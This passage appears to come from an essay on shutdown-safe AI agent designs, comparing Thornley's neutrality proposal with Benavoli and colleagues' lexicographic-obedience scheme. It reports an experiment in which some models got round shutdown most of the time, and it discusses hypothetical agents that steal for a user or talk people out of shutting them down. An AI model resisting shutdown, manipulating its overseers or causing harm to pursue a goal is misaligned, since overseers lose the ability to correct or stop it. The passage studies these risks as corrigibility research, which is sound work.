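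Neutral agents can also be reckless. In one of Thornley's examples, an agent that cares only about its user's bank balance can work for $1 or steal $2, and will earn another $100 if it is still running afterwards. Early shutdown is 99% likely if it steals and 1% likely if it works. The agent steals anyway, because stealing leaves the balance a dollar higher whether or not it is shut down early. Thornley replies that people can then shut it down and train it to dislike stealing. This is a reasonable answer for small thefts, but not for irreversible harm.

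Whether these drawbacks are acceptable depends partly on how likely other agents are to resist shutdown. Thorstad describes an experiment by Jeremy Schlatter and colleagues, in which 13 models solved maths problems and learned partway through that asking for the next one would shut them down. Three of them, o3, GPT-5 and Grok 4, got round the shutdown between 88% and 95% of the time. Instructing the models to allow shutdown reduced the rate to 2% for o3 and 0% for GPT-5, but only to 72% for Grok 4. Researchers at Google DeepMind later eliminated the resistance in three leading models by explaining how to comply.

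Thorstad takes this as a sign that unclear instructions were much of the problem. That seems right for those 2025 models, but the finding is weaker evidence about future agents with strong goals of their own, which Thornley's safeguard is meant for.

### Giving shutdown absolute priority

Benavoli and colleagues propose an agent that gives shutdown instructions priority over everything else. If the agent instead added a value for obeying to the value of its task, a valuable enough task would outweigh obeying, just as a large enough reward outweighs any finite penalty for accidents.

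Their solution makes the agent prefer to shut down when a person tells it to and to stay on when told to stay on. It also gives obedience lexicographic priority over the task, so the task only decides between options that are equally obedient. These preferences violate the continuity axiom, whereas Thornley's proposal starts by giving up completeness.

This design avoids Thorstad's objection because the agent can prefer a longer run and ask for more time until someone tells it to stop. The design also applies to a problem that Schlatter and colleagues found: most models resisted shutdown more when the instruction to allow it was in the system prompt, where developers put their standing instructions, than when it was in the user's message. Benavoli and colleagues suggest giving the system prompt absolute priority over users' messages in the same way.

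The difficulty is that, before the instruction is given, the agent would have a motive to talk the person out of shutting it down. If obeying "shut down" and obeying "stay on" count equally, the task breaks the tie, and the agent can do more of its task if the person says "stay on". A neutral agent wouldn't give anything up to influence the instruction. Stefánsson's objection about trivial differences also applies, since the agent would give up any amount of useful work for a tiny increase in the chance of obeying correctly.

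Benavoli and colleagues' case is theoretical, and they note that this kind of preference is hard to learn from people's choices. DReST has at least changed how trained models behave. The two approaches could also help each other, since Thornley notes that even a weak and unreliable aversion to resisting shutdown gives resistance a greater downside for the agent, and a neutral agent won't accept that downside.
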